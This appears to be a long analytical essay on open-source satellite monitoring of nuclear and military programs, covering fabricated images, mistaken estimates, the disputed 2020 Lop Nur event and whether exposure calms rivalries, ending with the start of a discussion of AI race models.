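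Monitors could still use building and air quality permits if satellite images were restricted. They could also use aerial photographs, since satellite licenses don't cover aircraft. A photographer documented the extra gas turbines in Memphis from the air. These alternatives are best in the United States, where many permits are public. In an allied country with fewer public records, sharp satellite images may be the only independent check on a company's claims.

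The security case for hiding AI sites would also be weaker than for hiding troops, because a data center doesn't move and its location is often public. China could keep photographing American sites with its own satellites, so a hold would mainly affect the public and countries without good satellites. If American companies kept selling images of Chinese data centers, independent estimates would become less reliable for American sites but not for Chinese ones, and a Chinese official would have good reason to distrust a comparison based on them.

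## Concealment, faked images and mistaken findings

A wrong finding is harder to notice than an image withheld by a satellite company, because the analyst knows when an image is missing. A finding can be wrong because the watched state hid or disguised something, the image is fake, or the analyst misread a genuine one.

### India's tests and Iraq's decoys

In late 1995 American spy satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in India's western desert. The American ambassador showed Indian officials an image, and India called off the test under American pressure. In May 1998 India exploded five nuclear devices at Pokhran over three days. American intelligence learned of the first explosions from the Indian prime minister's announcement.

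By 1998 Indian officials had a good idea of what the satellites could detect, and they hid the new preparations far better. American analysts also wrongly assumed that India's leaders would weigh the consequences of testing as Americans would, according to David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the official inquiry. India's governing party had campaigned on acquiring nuclear weapons.

Decoys cause the opposite mistake, in which observers count weapons that don't exist. During the 1991 Gulf War, aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. The US Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any, and concluded that most of the targets were probably decoys or ordinary vehicles such as tanker trucks. Pilots had only moments to decide. An image analyst can study a silo field for months, so decoys are less of a problem there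 than when counting trucks in a single image.

### Whether publishing teaches states what to hide

In 2013 Western media reported that satellite images showed hot water flowing from a cooling line at North Korea's Yongbyon reactor, a sign that the reactor was running. North Korea then tried to conceal the line, according to Puccioni and Ashdown in *Raising standards*, a 2019 article in Jane's Intelligence Review. Analysts therefore risked losing a valuable clue. Puccioni and Ashdown think a state is more likely to react to publicity about a monitoring capability it already knew of than to learn of a new one from such reports.

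How much a state can do with such a lesson depends on how hard the signature is to hide. A water pipe is easy to hide, but a grid of 120 silos or the cooling equipment of a large data center would be much harder. China kept building at all three of its silo fields after researchers had published the locations and explained how they recognized them. The case for keeping a signature secret is therefore strongest when it is easy to hide and analysts still need it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the finding.

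Sometimes a state wants outsiders to see its weapons. In April 2009 North Korea launched a rocket during the few minutes when one of the few high-resolution commercial satellites was overhead. Puccioni and Ashdown suggest that it may have timed the launch to get publicity. If so, analysts who published the images were helping to advertise a weapon.

Hiding a site can also backfire. In 2018 Korda reported that the Russian mapping service Yandex had blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey, which revealed their exact locations. Researchers can usually find a clear image of a blurred site on another service.

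### Fabricated satellite images

A false image may be a genuine photograph with the wrong date, an altered photograph or an invention. In 2014 Russia's defense ministry published satellite images that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers within range of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 on the day it was shot down. Bellingcat determined that the images had been taken on earlier dates and that the ministry had altered them.

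After India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, an image circulated that supposedly showed a destroyed Indian fighter at Adampur air base. The independent analyst Damien Symon found that the image predated the conflict and showed an aircraft undergoing maintenance, with soot on the ground nearby. Early in the 2026 Iran war, Iranian media carried fake images of damage to an American base in Bahrain. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* that the forger appeared to have used Google Earth images and Google's AI.

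On July 30, 2026, Google made it much easier to fake satellite images by adding an image generator to Google Earth. Users could zoom in on a place and type what should appear there. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, asked for a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, among other things, and told Brumfiel that the tool had not refused any of his requests. In *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Korda made a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and challenged readers to tell them apart.

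Google withdrew the tool after a day, saying it would work on stronger safeguards. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports the company's defense that other Google Earth users could not see the generated images and that each had a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. Google had also said that anyone unsure about an image could check for the watermark with its apps. FAS reports that researchers quickly disproved this, and argues that few people who see a shocking image would check anyway. A missing watermark would prove little, because other image generators may not add one. University of Washington researchers had earlier made convincing fake satellite images to build a program that detects them, according to Freethink's *Can we stop "deepfake geography"?* Such programs need updating as the generators improve.

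Comparing the image with other evidence is a sturdier test. Analysts have three main ways to do it:

- **Archives.** A forger who starts from an old photograph usually leaves most of it unchanged. If an analyst finds an older image with the same parked cars and the same shadows, the "new" one is probably an altered copy. Shadows also help with dates. At midday in Bahrain, a ten-meter building casts a shadow of about half a meter in late June and nearly 12 meters in late December.
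- **A second satellite.** The free Sentinel-2 images can expose invented damage to a large building, just as they helped confirm real damage at American bases, but not a fake missile launcher.
- **Provenance records.** Satellite companies keep catalogs of when each satellite photographed each place. A publisher who gives the catalog number lets others obtain the original and compare the two. A company can also sign the file digitally, so that software will detect any later change.

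Provenance records also protect genuine images, which officials can now more easily dismiss as fake. The records would not help if the supplier altered the image. FAS worries that a government could ask a mapping service to disguise a new silo as something innocent instead of blurring it. A Dutch company once sold FAS a doctored image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands. Buying images from companies in different countries offers some protection, because one government would have trouble getting all of them to make the same change.

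### The 3,000-warhead estimate

The best-known exaggeration in this field was based on genuine material. In November 2011 the Washington Post reported on a 363-page study by Georgetown University students of the tunnels where China's missile force hides its weapons. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown, had led the work for three years. Chinese state media had described about 5,000 kilometers of tunnels. Karber suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, while the usual estimates ran from 80 to 400.

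The students had used Google Earth, Chinese military journals and manuals, blogs, and a television drama about missile troops. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced claims of a very large Chinese arsenal to an essay posted on an internet discussion group in the mid-1990s. Chinese websites had repeated the essay until its claims seemed to come from several sources.

Kristensen objected that China had not produced enough material for so many bombs. Independent estimates at the time put its stock of weapons plutonium at about 1.8 metric tons, enough for 450 warheads at four kilograms each. An arsenal of 3,000 would need 12 tons, and the extra reactors and processing plants required to produce it would have been much easier to detect than a tunnel.

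Karber replied that he didn't know how many weapons China had, and that nobody else in the arms control community did either. He was right about the exact number, but that did little to support his figure of 3,000. The length of a tunnel is a poor guide to how many warheads it contains, because a force that survives by moving around needs far more space than it occupies at any one time. Kristensen and colleagues estimated in 2026 that China had about 620 warheads, which even after years of rapid growth was about a fifth of Karber's figure.

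Even so, the study had a wide audience. Senior Pentagon officials circulated it before the Post's article appeared, and Congress, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2013, ordered US Strategic Command to report on the tunnels. The students had gathered useful material on the tunnels, but the warhead figure attracted most of the attention.

### Drilling at Lop Nur

Even good satellite images may not show an analyst what a structure is for. NPR's *A New Tunnel Is Spotted At A Chinese Nuclear Test Site* (2021) describes how Renny Babiarz, who used to work for the Pentagon's National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, spotted a possible new tunnel in Planet's images of Lop Nur, China's old nuclear test site in Xinjiang. He said at the time that the tunnel's purpose was far from clear.

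His later discoveries appear in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *China quietly rebuilds secretive base for nuclear test*, a reprint of a December 2023 New York Times article. In early 2021 he noticed road-building machines in an empty area and followed the new road into a range of hills. By July, builders there were setting up a drilling rig nearly 27 meters tall. He estimated from the stack of drill pipes beside it that the shaft would be at least 500 meters deep. In 2022 he found a second drilling site, where crews had carefully covered the support equipment.

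The shafts are more suspicious than the tunnels. A tunnel can hold either a small nuclear explosion or a subcritical experiment, in which scientists blow up nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows subcritical experiments. Patrick Rowe, a former director of drilling at the American test site in Nevada, said the United States never put them in vertical shafts because drilling cost too much. But the physicist Richard Garwin thought China might be drilling only to be ready in case another country tested first, and an analyst can't tell from a shaft alone whether a country plans to test or is taking a precaution.

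For *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification*, Open Nuclear Network's analysts studied the Chinese, American, Russian and North Korean test sites from July 2023 to March 2024. They found maintenance at all four and modernization at most of them. They saw no sign that any country was about to test, but they could not exclude very small underground nuclear explosions, which may leave nothing visible to satellites. Suspicion is mutual. Arms Control Wonk (2023) notes that Russia, and probably China, have similar doubts about American activity.

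### A weak signal from June 2020

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. He said China had used "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock and the tremor is weaker.

The public evidence comes mainly from a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometers from Lop Nur. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, reports that the station recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He wouldn't say whether the government had other intelligence.

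The CTBTO, which runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, said on February 6 that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On February 17 it disclosed two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and said it could not determine their cause with confidence (CTBTO 2026). In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why the second statement came so much later. The two statements are compatible, however, because the network can identify nuclear tests only above the equivalent of about 500 tons of TNT, and these events were far smaller.

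The coordinates in the second statement are about 60 kilometers apart, and Osugi places them more than 100 kilometers from the test site. Estimated locations for such weak events can be badly wrong, so these distances don't rule out a Chinese test, but they fit poorly with a single explosion at Lop Nur.

The shape of the signal was inconclusive too. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces mostly compression waves, while an earthquake involves rock sliding along a fault and usually produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that watches for nuclear tests, found strong compression waves. But small earthquakes can look the same, especially when only one good station records them. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation (Xiaodon Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026).

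Even if the event was an explosion, its estimated size depends on the cavity. Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tons. The table multiplies those figures by the reduction factors that Liang takes from a 2012 National Academies of Sciences report, and by one for tunnel-shaped cavities from Kitov (2026), *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*.

| Type of cavity | Reduction in apparent yield | True yield if it looks like 3 tons | True yield if it looks like 15 tons |
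|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 tons | 15 tons |
| Tunnel-shaped | 5 to 10 times | 15 to 30 tons | 75 to 150 tons |
| Large cavity in rock | 20 to 40 times | 60 to 120 tons | 300 to 600 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 times (the most on record) | 210 tons | 1,050 tons |

The estimates range from 3 tons to about a kiloton, so the choice of cavity matters more than the seismic measurement. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suitable for decoupling because it is in a salt lake. Liang points out that China's known tests there were in granite and other rock, which makes the bottom row less likely. Rock also cracks, and Kitov notes that gas escaping through the cracks could expose a test that seismic stations had missed. Osugi found no announcement that anyone had detected radioactive material from this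 event.

Kitov searched three days of the network's data for signals like those of past events and found 30 small events in an area roughly the size of France, 12 of them on June 22. Twenty occurred between 6:00 and 15:00, and he attributes most of them to mining and other industry. No analyst had reviewed these automatic detections, but they suggest that a small tremor in the region is not unusual in itself.

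Satellite images didn't show whether a test had taken place at Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez, who work at a Washington think tank, compared images of the northern tunnels from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. They warn that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the base, or in the same tunnels without leaving a visible trace.

An inspection might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and the United States and China are among the nine countries that still need to ratify it. On September 30, 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, The Straits Times, 2026). The explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled"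 Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). The experiment may help with future signals, but it can't add stations to the 2020 record. In an October 9 speech, the head of the Arms Control Association said that the data remained inconclusive and that nobody had independently confirmed the accusation (Kimball, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

### Review, corrections and incentives

Publishing coordinates and image dates lets other people check a claim. Osugi could measure the distance from the test site because CTBTO had given the coordinates, and he later corrected an error in that distance with a dated note. Saying how confident one is also helps, provided readers can see the reasons. NORSAR explained its doubts, while Yeaw presented his conclusion as near-certain and declined to say whether he had more evidence.

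Outside review is the weakest safeguard. Puccioni and Ashdown report that few people have the training to review satellite analysis, and that those who do often work for competing groups. Editors and fact-checkers seldom know enough to question an image as they would question a document. The Federation of American Scientists is training more analysts, and its 2026 course had more than two dozen participants, according to its *Publication Archive*.

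Intelligence agencies have stricter procedures. Their image analysts train for months, and a second person normally checks each analysis before release. But secrecy keeps outsiders from finding the agencies' mistakes, and former officials who notice an error in public work may be unable to explain it without breaking the law. India's tests showed that a whole agency can share a wrong assumption.

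Journalists work under deadlines and benefit from publishing first, but they also have editors, corrections columns and a long tradition of debating ethics. Independent analysts are also tempted to publish quickly, and Puccioni and Ashdown write that some face fewer consequences than others for mistakes. Analysts who depend on grants and press attention have a reason to prefer alarming interpretations, though a group that has spent decades building a reputation has more to lose from a serious mistake.

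Publishing an accurate finding can still do harm. In March 2011 a Jane's analyst saw in satellite images that all the damaged reactors at Fukushima were in worse condition than the Japanese government had admitted. Publishing this could have informed people near the plant, or caused panic during the evacuation. In July 2019 analysts, satellite companies and journalists met in Boulder, Colorado, to discuss such choices. They proposed a professional association, formal accreditation and university courses. Subramaniam Vincent, the ethicist who moderated the meeting, thought it might be too early for a written code.

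Puccioni and Ashdown also ask whether analysts would apply their standards evenly. If a Chinese group used commercial images to publish detailed, accurate accounts of American deployments during a war, Western analysts might have to endorse the quality of the work even if they objected to its purpose.

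## Whether exposing weapons programs calms or inflames rivalries

A true finding about a rival's weapons can reduce fear or add to it. Most of the evidence concerns what governments learned from their own spies and satellites and could keep secret. Independent monitors publish their findings, so voters, legislators and neighboring countries also learn of them, and the effects can be quite different.

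### The arguments on each side

A government that can't count a rival's weapons has to guess, and a cautious one guesses high. A reliable count removes the need to guess. Exposure may also discourage secret construction, because a hidden missile base is less useful to a state that expects someone to find it.

Published images also give people in both countries the same facts to argue from. NK News' *Who's Deceiving Whom?* says outside checks on official weapons claims became more urgent after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Governments oversee their own intelligence agencies and decide which findings to release, so without outside checks the public has little protection against a selective account.

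However, revealing a weapon's location can help an attacker plan a counterforce strike, meaning an attack on an opponent's weapons before they can be used. Exposure might also tempt a country to attack a rival's program before it produces a weapon.

Exposure can also force leaders to react in public. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles six days before he announced them on television. Good Authority points out that he could keep the crisis secret at first because the government controlled the photographs. If a news website had published them first, he would have had to decide what to do while Congress and the public were already demanding an answer.

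### What the rival believed before

Much depends on what the other side expected. Suppose a military planner wants two warheads for every enemy missile.

| Missiles the planner assumed | Missiles that exposure shows | Warheads wanted before | Warheads wanted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 120 | 1,000 | 240 |
| 50 | 300 | 100 | 600 |

Exposing a weapons program can lower the demands of a rival's military planners, because planners often prepare for the worst plausible case. Suppose a planner thinks the other side has between 50 and 350 missiles, most likely 200, and so asks for 700 warheads, two for each of the 350. If images show 200 missiles, the demand falls to 400 warheads, even though the best guess was right. It falls even if the images show 300, and rises only if they show more than 350. If planners always worked from their best guess, they would err in both directions, and there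 would be no general reason to expect exposure to lower their demands.

The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes Kennedy as wanting any mistake made in an age of uncertainty to be "on the side of security."

This is a strong argument for accurate counting, but it applies better to governments than to the public. Most citizens have no estimate of a rival's missiles, so almost any new number looks like an increase. Outside analysts also tend to publish discoveries, and the press will cover a field of 120 silos but usually not a search that finds empty desert.

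### The missile gap

The clearest case of a false fear began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives the secret estimates that American intelligence agencies made over the next four years.

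| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in service |

Even the last figure turned out to be somewhat high. The agencies had learned a good deal about the missile itself by monitoring test flights, but they couldn't search the vast areas where the Soviet Union might be deploying it. They decided that a lack of firm evidence did not mean a lack of missiles. In an unpublished note from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who led the drafting of the estimates, wrote that the evidence on numbers was so poor that analysts would have preferred to give no figures. They gave figures anyway because the threat was so serious and defense planners needed them.

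The agencies did not publish their estimates, but politicians publicly used their general conclusions and sometimes specific ones. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a declassified recollection from the National Security Agency, describes press reports that the Soviet Union had hundreds of working launchers. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap a major issue in his 1960 campaign. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief because it made his country look stronger.

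Fear after the Soviet successes of 1957 led to heavy American spending on weapons. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history, that the United States responded by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once.

American satellites then provided the missing evidence. The first successful Corona spy satellite flight, in August 1960, narrowed the range of estimates. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to a mission in late 1961, somewhat after the CIA had sharply lowered its estimate. The issue was politically awkward for Kennedy, by then president. In February 1961 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said there was no evidence of a large-scale Soviet effort, and the White House disowned the remark.

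The correction had some of the effects we would expect if exposure calms rivalries. Bird and Bird say it gave the government a basis for rethinking weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. It also exposed Khrushchev's bluff during the crisis over Berlin.

But it did not end the American buildup, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the false gap helped set patterns in the arms race that lasted throughout the Cold War. Once programs have started, contractors, military services and members of Congress have reasons to keep them going. A later correction can therefore save less than an accurate estimate at the start would have.

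Exposing a country's weakness can reassure its rival but also give the country a reason to build more weapons. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defense secretary, announced that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Khrushchev could no longer bluff about Soviet strength, and many historians think this helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba the following year. A declassified estimate published by the State Department put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 ICBM launchers in mid-1964, at least eight times the highest figure from September 1961. Exposure was not the main cause of that growth, because the Soviet Union had decided in about 1958 to build few of its clumsy first missiles and wait for better ones.

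The missile gap is mainly evidence about knowledge that a government keeps to itself. A government satellite took the photographs, officials kept them secret, and the administration chose when to announce what they showed. The public debate was less accurate than the secret one. If outsiders could have bought such images in 1960, the claim of a large gap would have been much harder to maintain through that year's election.

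### Whether satellites prevent wars

The United States and the Soviet Union kept watching each other from orbit for the rest of the Cold War, and other countries later did the same. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, tested whether this made serious conflict less likely. They examined which countries had reconnaissance satellites from 1950 to 2010 and which pairs of countries had military disputes with high casualties. Such disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did.

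Early and Gartzke explain the result in an article for the Lowy Institute. Most spying stops working once the target discovers it, because the target can arrest the spy or fix the computer. A satellite keeps working even when everyone knows about it, because a large army is hard to hide and attacking the satellite could start a war. A potential attacker therefore knows it will probably lose the advantage of surprise, and the potential victim has less reason to strike first out of fear.

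The finding that an attacker's satellites also reduce conflict is more surprising. Early and Gartzke suggest that when one side has an obvious advantage, the other usually makes concessions instead of fighting. If so, fewer wars would partly reflect successful pressure, and the weaker country might not regard that as calm.

The study covers many countries over six decades, and the result held after Early and Gartzke accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. But countries did not get satellites at random. The first three to have them (the United States, the Soviet Union and China) also had nuclear weapons, which could have discouraged the same wars. "Significantly" is used here in its statistical sense, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance but may be small.

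The result concerns government satellites, and high-quality commercial images were widely available for only about ten years of the period studied. Early and Gartzke expect commercial images to reduce major wars further. Their theory gives some reason to think so, because in it open observation deters surprise attacks, but their data can't yet show it.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a difficult case for the theory. Commercial images showed the buildup for months, though they could not show whether President Putin had decided to invade. American and British officials publicly predicted when and where the attack would come, but Russia still invaded. Writing for 360info, Gartzke and Early answer that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, as security cameras do. They say Putin openly used the possibility of an invasion to make demands of NATO, so many observers thought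 he was bluffing.

They credit exposure with forcing Russian commanders to adjust their plans, and some observers think the images made the international response faster and larger. Those are benefits for Ukraine, but they came after deterrence had failed.

### How commercial images change public opinion

Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) studied public exposure directly in *Private Eyes in the Sky*. They ran survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people different versions of a story and compare their answers. Random assignment lets researchers attribute differences in the answers to the story.

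In one study, commercial satellite images changed people's views of leaders and their foreign policies. The direction of the change depended on what the images showed. Images could weaken or strengthen the effect of a government's claim.

Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos begin with the 2018 meeting between President Trump and the North Korean leader, after which Trump wrote that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, news organizations published commercial images identifying 13 hidden missile bases there. The bases may not have broken the terms of the summit agreement, but they made Trump's claim much harder to believe. After a second summit failed in February 2019, new images showed North Korea rebuilding a missile site it had partly dismantled. Eventually even Trump acknowledged that North Korea had expanded its arsenal.

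In that case the images undermined a reassuring claim, but images could also undermine an alarming one, as pictures of empty launch sites might have done in 1960. The experiments therefore support the view that outsiders can constrain a leader, but they don't show that the constraint usually favors confrontation.

Participants in the survey experiments read an account once, while real voters hear politicians and commentators dispute it for weeks. The experiments also can't show how a rival state would respond to seeing its secrets in a foreign newspaper.

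### The American reaction to China's silos

The discovery of China's three silo fields in 2021 resembles the example of a planner who assumes 50 missiles and finds 300. China previously had about 20 silos for its older liquid-fueled missiles, and the three fields eventually added 320.

American officials confirmed the discovery in alarming terms. US Strategic Command said the public had found what the command had been saying all along, so the discovery gave it support for a case it was already making. Within days of the Hami announcement, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos had warned in *Good Authority* that such images might push leaders toward more confrontational policies.

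In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads and would at least double that number within a decade. In November 2021 it raised its forecast to at least 1,000 by 2030. But military planners probably already knew about China's missile silos and would have responded even if no one had published images of them.

CNAS's *Long Shadows* (2022) illustrates how hard it is to isolate the effect of exposure. It concluded that the world was entering a nuclear era with several major rivals, but attributed the change to Russia's conduct and the decline of arms control as well as to China's growing arsenal. The invasion of Ukraine would have made Americans more worried about nuclear risk regardless of what analysts had found in the Chinese desert.

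Public exposure had a clearer effect on the debate in Congress. In early 2023 Strategic Command notified Congress that China had more land-based ICBM launchers than the United States. Republican leaders on the armed services committees responded by calling for larger or more capable American forces. The comparison was accurate, but it counted silos whether or not they held missiles, and many of the launchers may have been empty. It could therefore lead people to overestimate China's missile force, as Americans overestimated the Soviet Union's during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

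Images that reveal missile silos but not their contents can add hundreds of warheads to the number a military planner wants. An American planner who assigned two warheads to each of China's 320 new silos would want 640, about 41% of the 1,550 that New START allowed the United States to deploy. If only 100 silos held missiles and the planner knew which ones, 200 warheads would be enough. The nuclear expert James Acton suggested that China might have wanted outsiders to see the silos as part of a shell game, in which a smaller number of missiles is hidden among many silos.

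New START also delayed any American response. The United States was already close to the treaty's limits, so it had little room to deploy more warheads before February 2026, whatever its officials thought of China. The full effect of the exposure on American forces may appear only now that those limits have ended.

There is little sign that exposure restrained China, which kept building. It held one formal arms control meeting with the United States in November 2023, then suspended the talks the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

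### When governments hide other countries' violations

China's silos did not violate any limit. When a country does break a rule, Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, publicizing the violation can weaken the rule, although most people assume that publicity helps enforce it by shaming the violator and letting others organize a response.

Countries follow a rule partly because they believe that nearly everyone else does. News of violations can make them think that breaking the rule is common and less shameful, which Carnegie and Carson call the pessimism mechanism. Under their threat mechanism, a country that learns of a neighbor's secret bomb may want its own for protection.

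They set out the argument as a game with a violator, a neighbor and an enforcer that can see the violation and choose whether to reveal it. In a simplified version, let *v* be the value to the neighbor of each country that keeps the rule, *b* the benefit at home of building its own bomb, and *d* the extra protection that its bomb would provide if the violator had one too. If *r* is the neighbor's estimate of the chance that the violator has a bomb, the neighbor will keep the rule as long as

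r < (v − b) ÷ d.

If *v* is 10, *b* is 6 and *d* is 8, the neighbor keeps the rule as long as it thinks the chance of a secret bomb is 50% or less. At 30% it will comply, but it will build its own bomb once someone proves that the secret one exists. An enforcer that can't make the violator disarm therefore has a reason to stay silent. The enforcer should reveal the program if publicity would make the violator give it up.

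Carnegie and Carson used declassified documents to compare these predictions with how the United States handled other countries' nuclear programs. It hid what it knew about the programs of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. It publicized eight others, counting Iraq's after 1990 as a separate case.

By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Arab states would seek their own bombs or Soviet protection, and that countries farther away would refuse to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would keep its weapons secret.

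The United States treated South Korea differently because it expected pressure to work. After learning of the country's program in 1975, officials leaked information to the press and threatened to cut military aid worth $225 million a year. South Korea suspended the program in December 1976. American officials doubted that they could stop Brazil's program but publicized it anyway, because they thought Argentina was unlikely to respond by building a bomb.

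Carnegie and Carson have a good answer to the objection that the United States was simply protecting its friends. They point out that Iraq and India were not American allies, and that the United States exposed programs in South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection. Relations with Israel and Pakistan could still have influenced those decisions.

A more serious problem is that the documents show only what officials expected publicity to do, not whether they were right. The *New York Times* reported on Israel's arsenal in 1970, and no Arab state has built a bomb since, though several tried. The remaining ambiguity about the arsenal may have helped prevent this, or officials may have exaggerated the danger of publicity.

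Carnegie and Carson accept that secrecy can also weaken a rule. If countries know that the enforcer hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them. In the example, a neighbor whose suspicion rose above 50% would build a bomb even if the country it feared had none. A monitor that has to report everything would avoid this problem, but it would also reveal violations that no one could reverse.

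Independent analysts make it harder for an enforcer to hide a violation, because no government can order all of them to stay silent. But they don't search every country regularly, so their silence is less reassuring than a clean report from inspectors.

Governments can also share intelligence privately with an international organization. Carnegie and Carson (2017) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to report violations but fear revealing how they found them, and that an organization able to keep secrets can reduce this problem. They develop the argument in a later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*. Commercial images also help governments protect their sources, but unlike private sharing, they don't keep the findings from neighboring states that may feel threatened.

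### Sensors and the survival of nuclear forces

Exposure could be most dangerous if it helped one country destroy another's nuclear weapons before they could be launched. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think better sensors and more accurate missiles are making such a strike easier. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 90% chance by 2017.

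Suppose an attacker aims two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently. About 166 silos would survive with the 1985 figure, and about two with the 2017 figure. A state that feared such an attack might build more missiles or prepare to launch them at the first warning.

Silos don't move, so even an old image is enough to target one. Missiles on trucks and submarines are much harder to find. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, says drones, ground sensors and radar satellites now provide far more data, and AI helps pick out targets from it. He expects countries to use many sensors together, first to learn an opponent's routes and routines in peacetime and then to practice following its forces. An analyst who publishes a weekly image of a missile base contributes little to such tracking.

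Critics accept the point about silos more readily than the rest. In letters to an American Physical Society newsletter in 2018, the physicist Alvin Saperstein objected that the argument identified no threat to missile submarines deep in the ocean. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT wrote that only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their nuclear weapons in silos, and that methods of hiding would improve along with sensors. China has since built fields of silos, which weakens their first point. The second remains important because Lieber and Press listed advances in finding weapons without a similar account of how states could hide them.

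Lieber and Press replied that during parts of the Cold War, the United States had trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. They also noted that bombers, mobile missiles and commanders often depend on fixed shelters. They agreed that rich countries would find it easier than poor ones to protect their forces.

Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, found no valid technical basis for treating American missile submarines as vulnerable. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, agrees that sensors are generally making nuclear forces less secure, but says that Cold War evidence can't establish how vulnerable today's submarines are. Lieber and Press acknowledge that their analysis of how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads does not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

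The danger is therefore greatest for small arsenals in small countries, and for missiles in fixed silos. It comes mainly from governments with advanced sensors and accurate weapons. Public images add little to what the United States can already see, though they could help a country that has missiles but lacks good satellites.

Better sensors may also make countries less willing to disarm. Lieber and Press argue that cutting nuclear weapons can be dangerous because it leaves an attacker with fewer targets, while no limits apply to accurate conventional weapons. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, shares the concern about vulnerable forces in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), but she is more hopeful that states can negotiate solutions as well as seek military ones.

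Ludvik notes that stronger countries have considered destroying a small nuclear power's weapons, but that no past crisis ended in such an attack. Countries have been more willing to bomb programs that had not yet produced a weapon, and have done so based on intelligence they had not made public. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a secret reactor in Syria that outside analysts had not identified. Israel then said nothing, partly so that Syria's president could choose not to retaliate without being publicly humiliated. By contrast, outsiders exposed Iran's Natanz plant in 2002, and inspectors arrived within months. Israel first bombed it in June 2025, after more than two decades of inspections, sanctions and sabotage.

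## Whether knowing a rival's AI progress makes a race safer

Governments that discovered a rival's missiles were usually reacting to weapons that already existed. In a race to build very powerful AI, they would be reacting to progress toward something nobody had finished, and each side might neglect safety to finish first. If the AI could cause a disaster for everyone, accurate information about the other side might leave both worse off. Several mathematical models show when that would happen.

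### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so

score = c − s,

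and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

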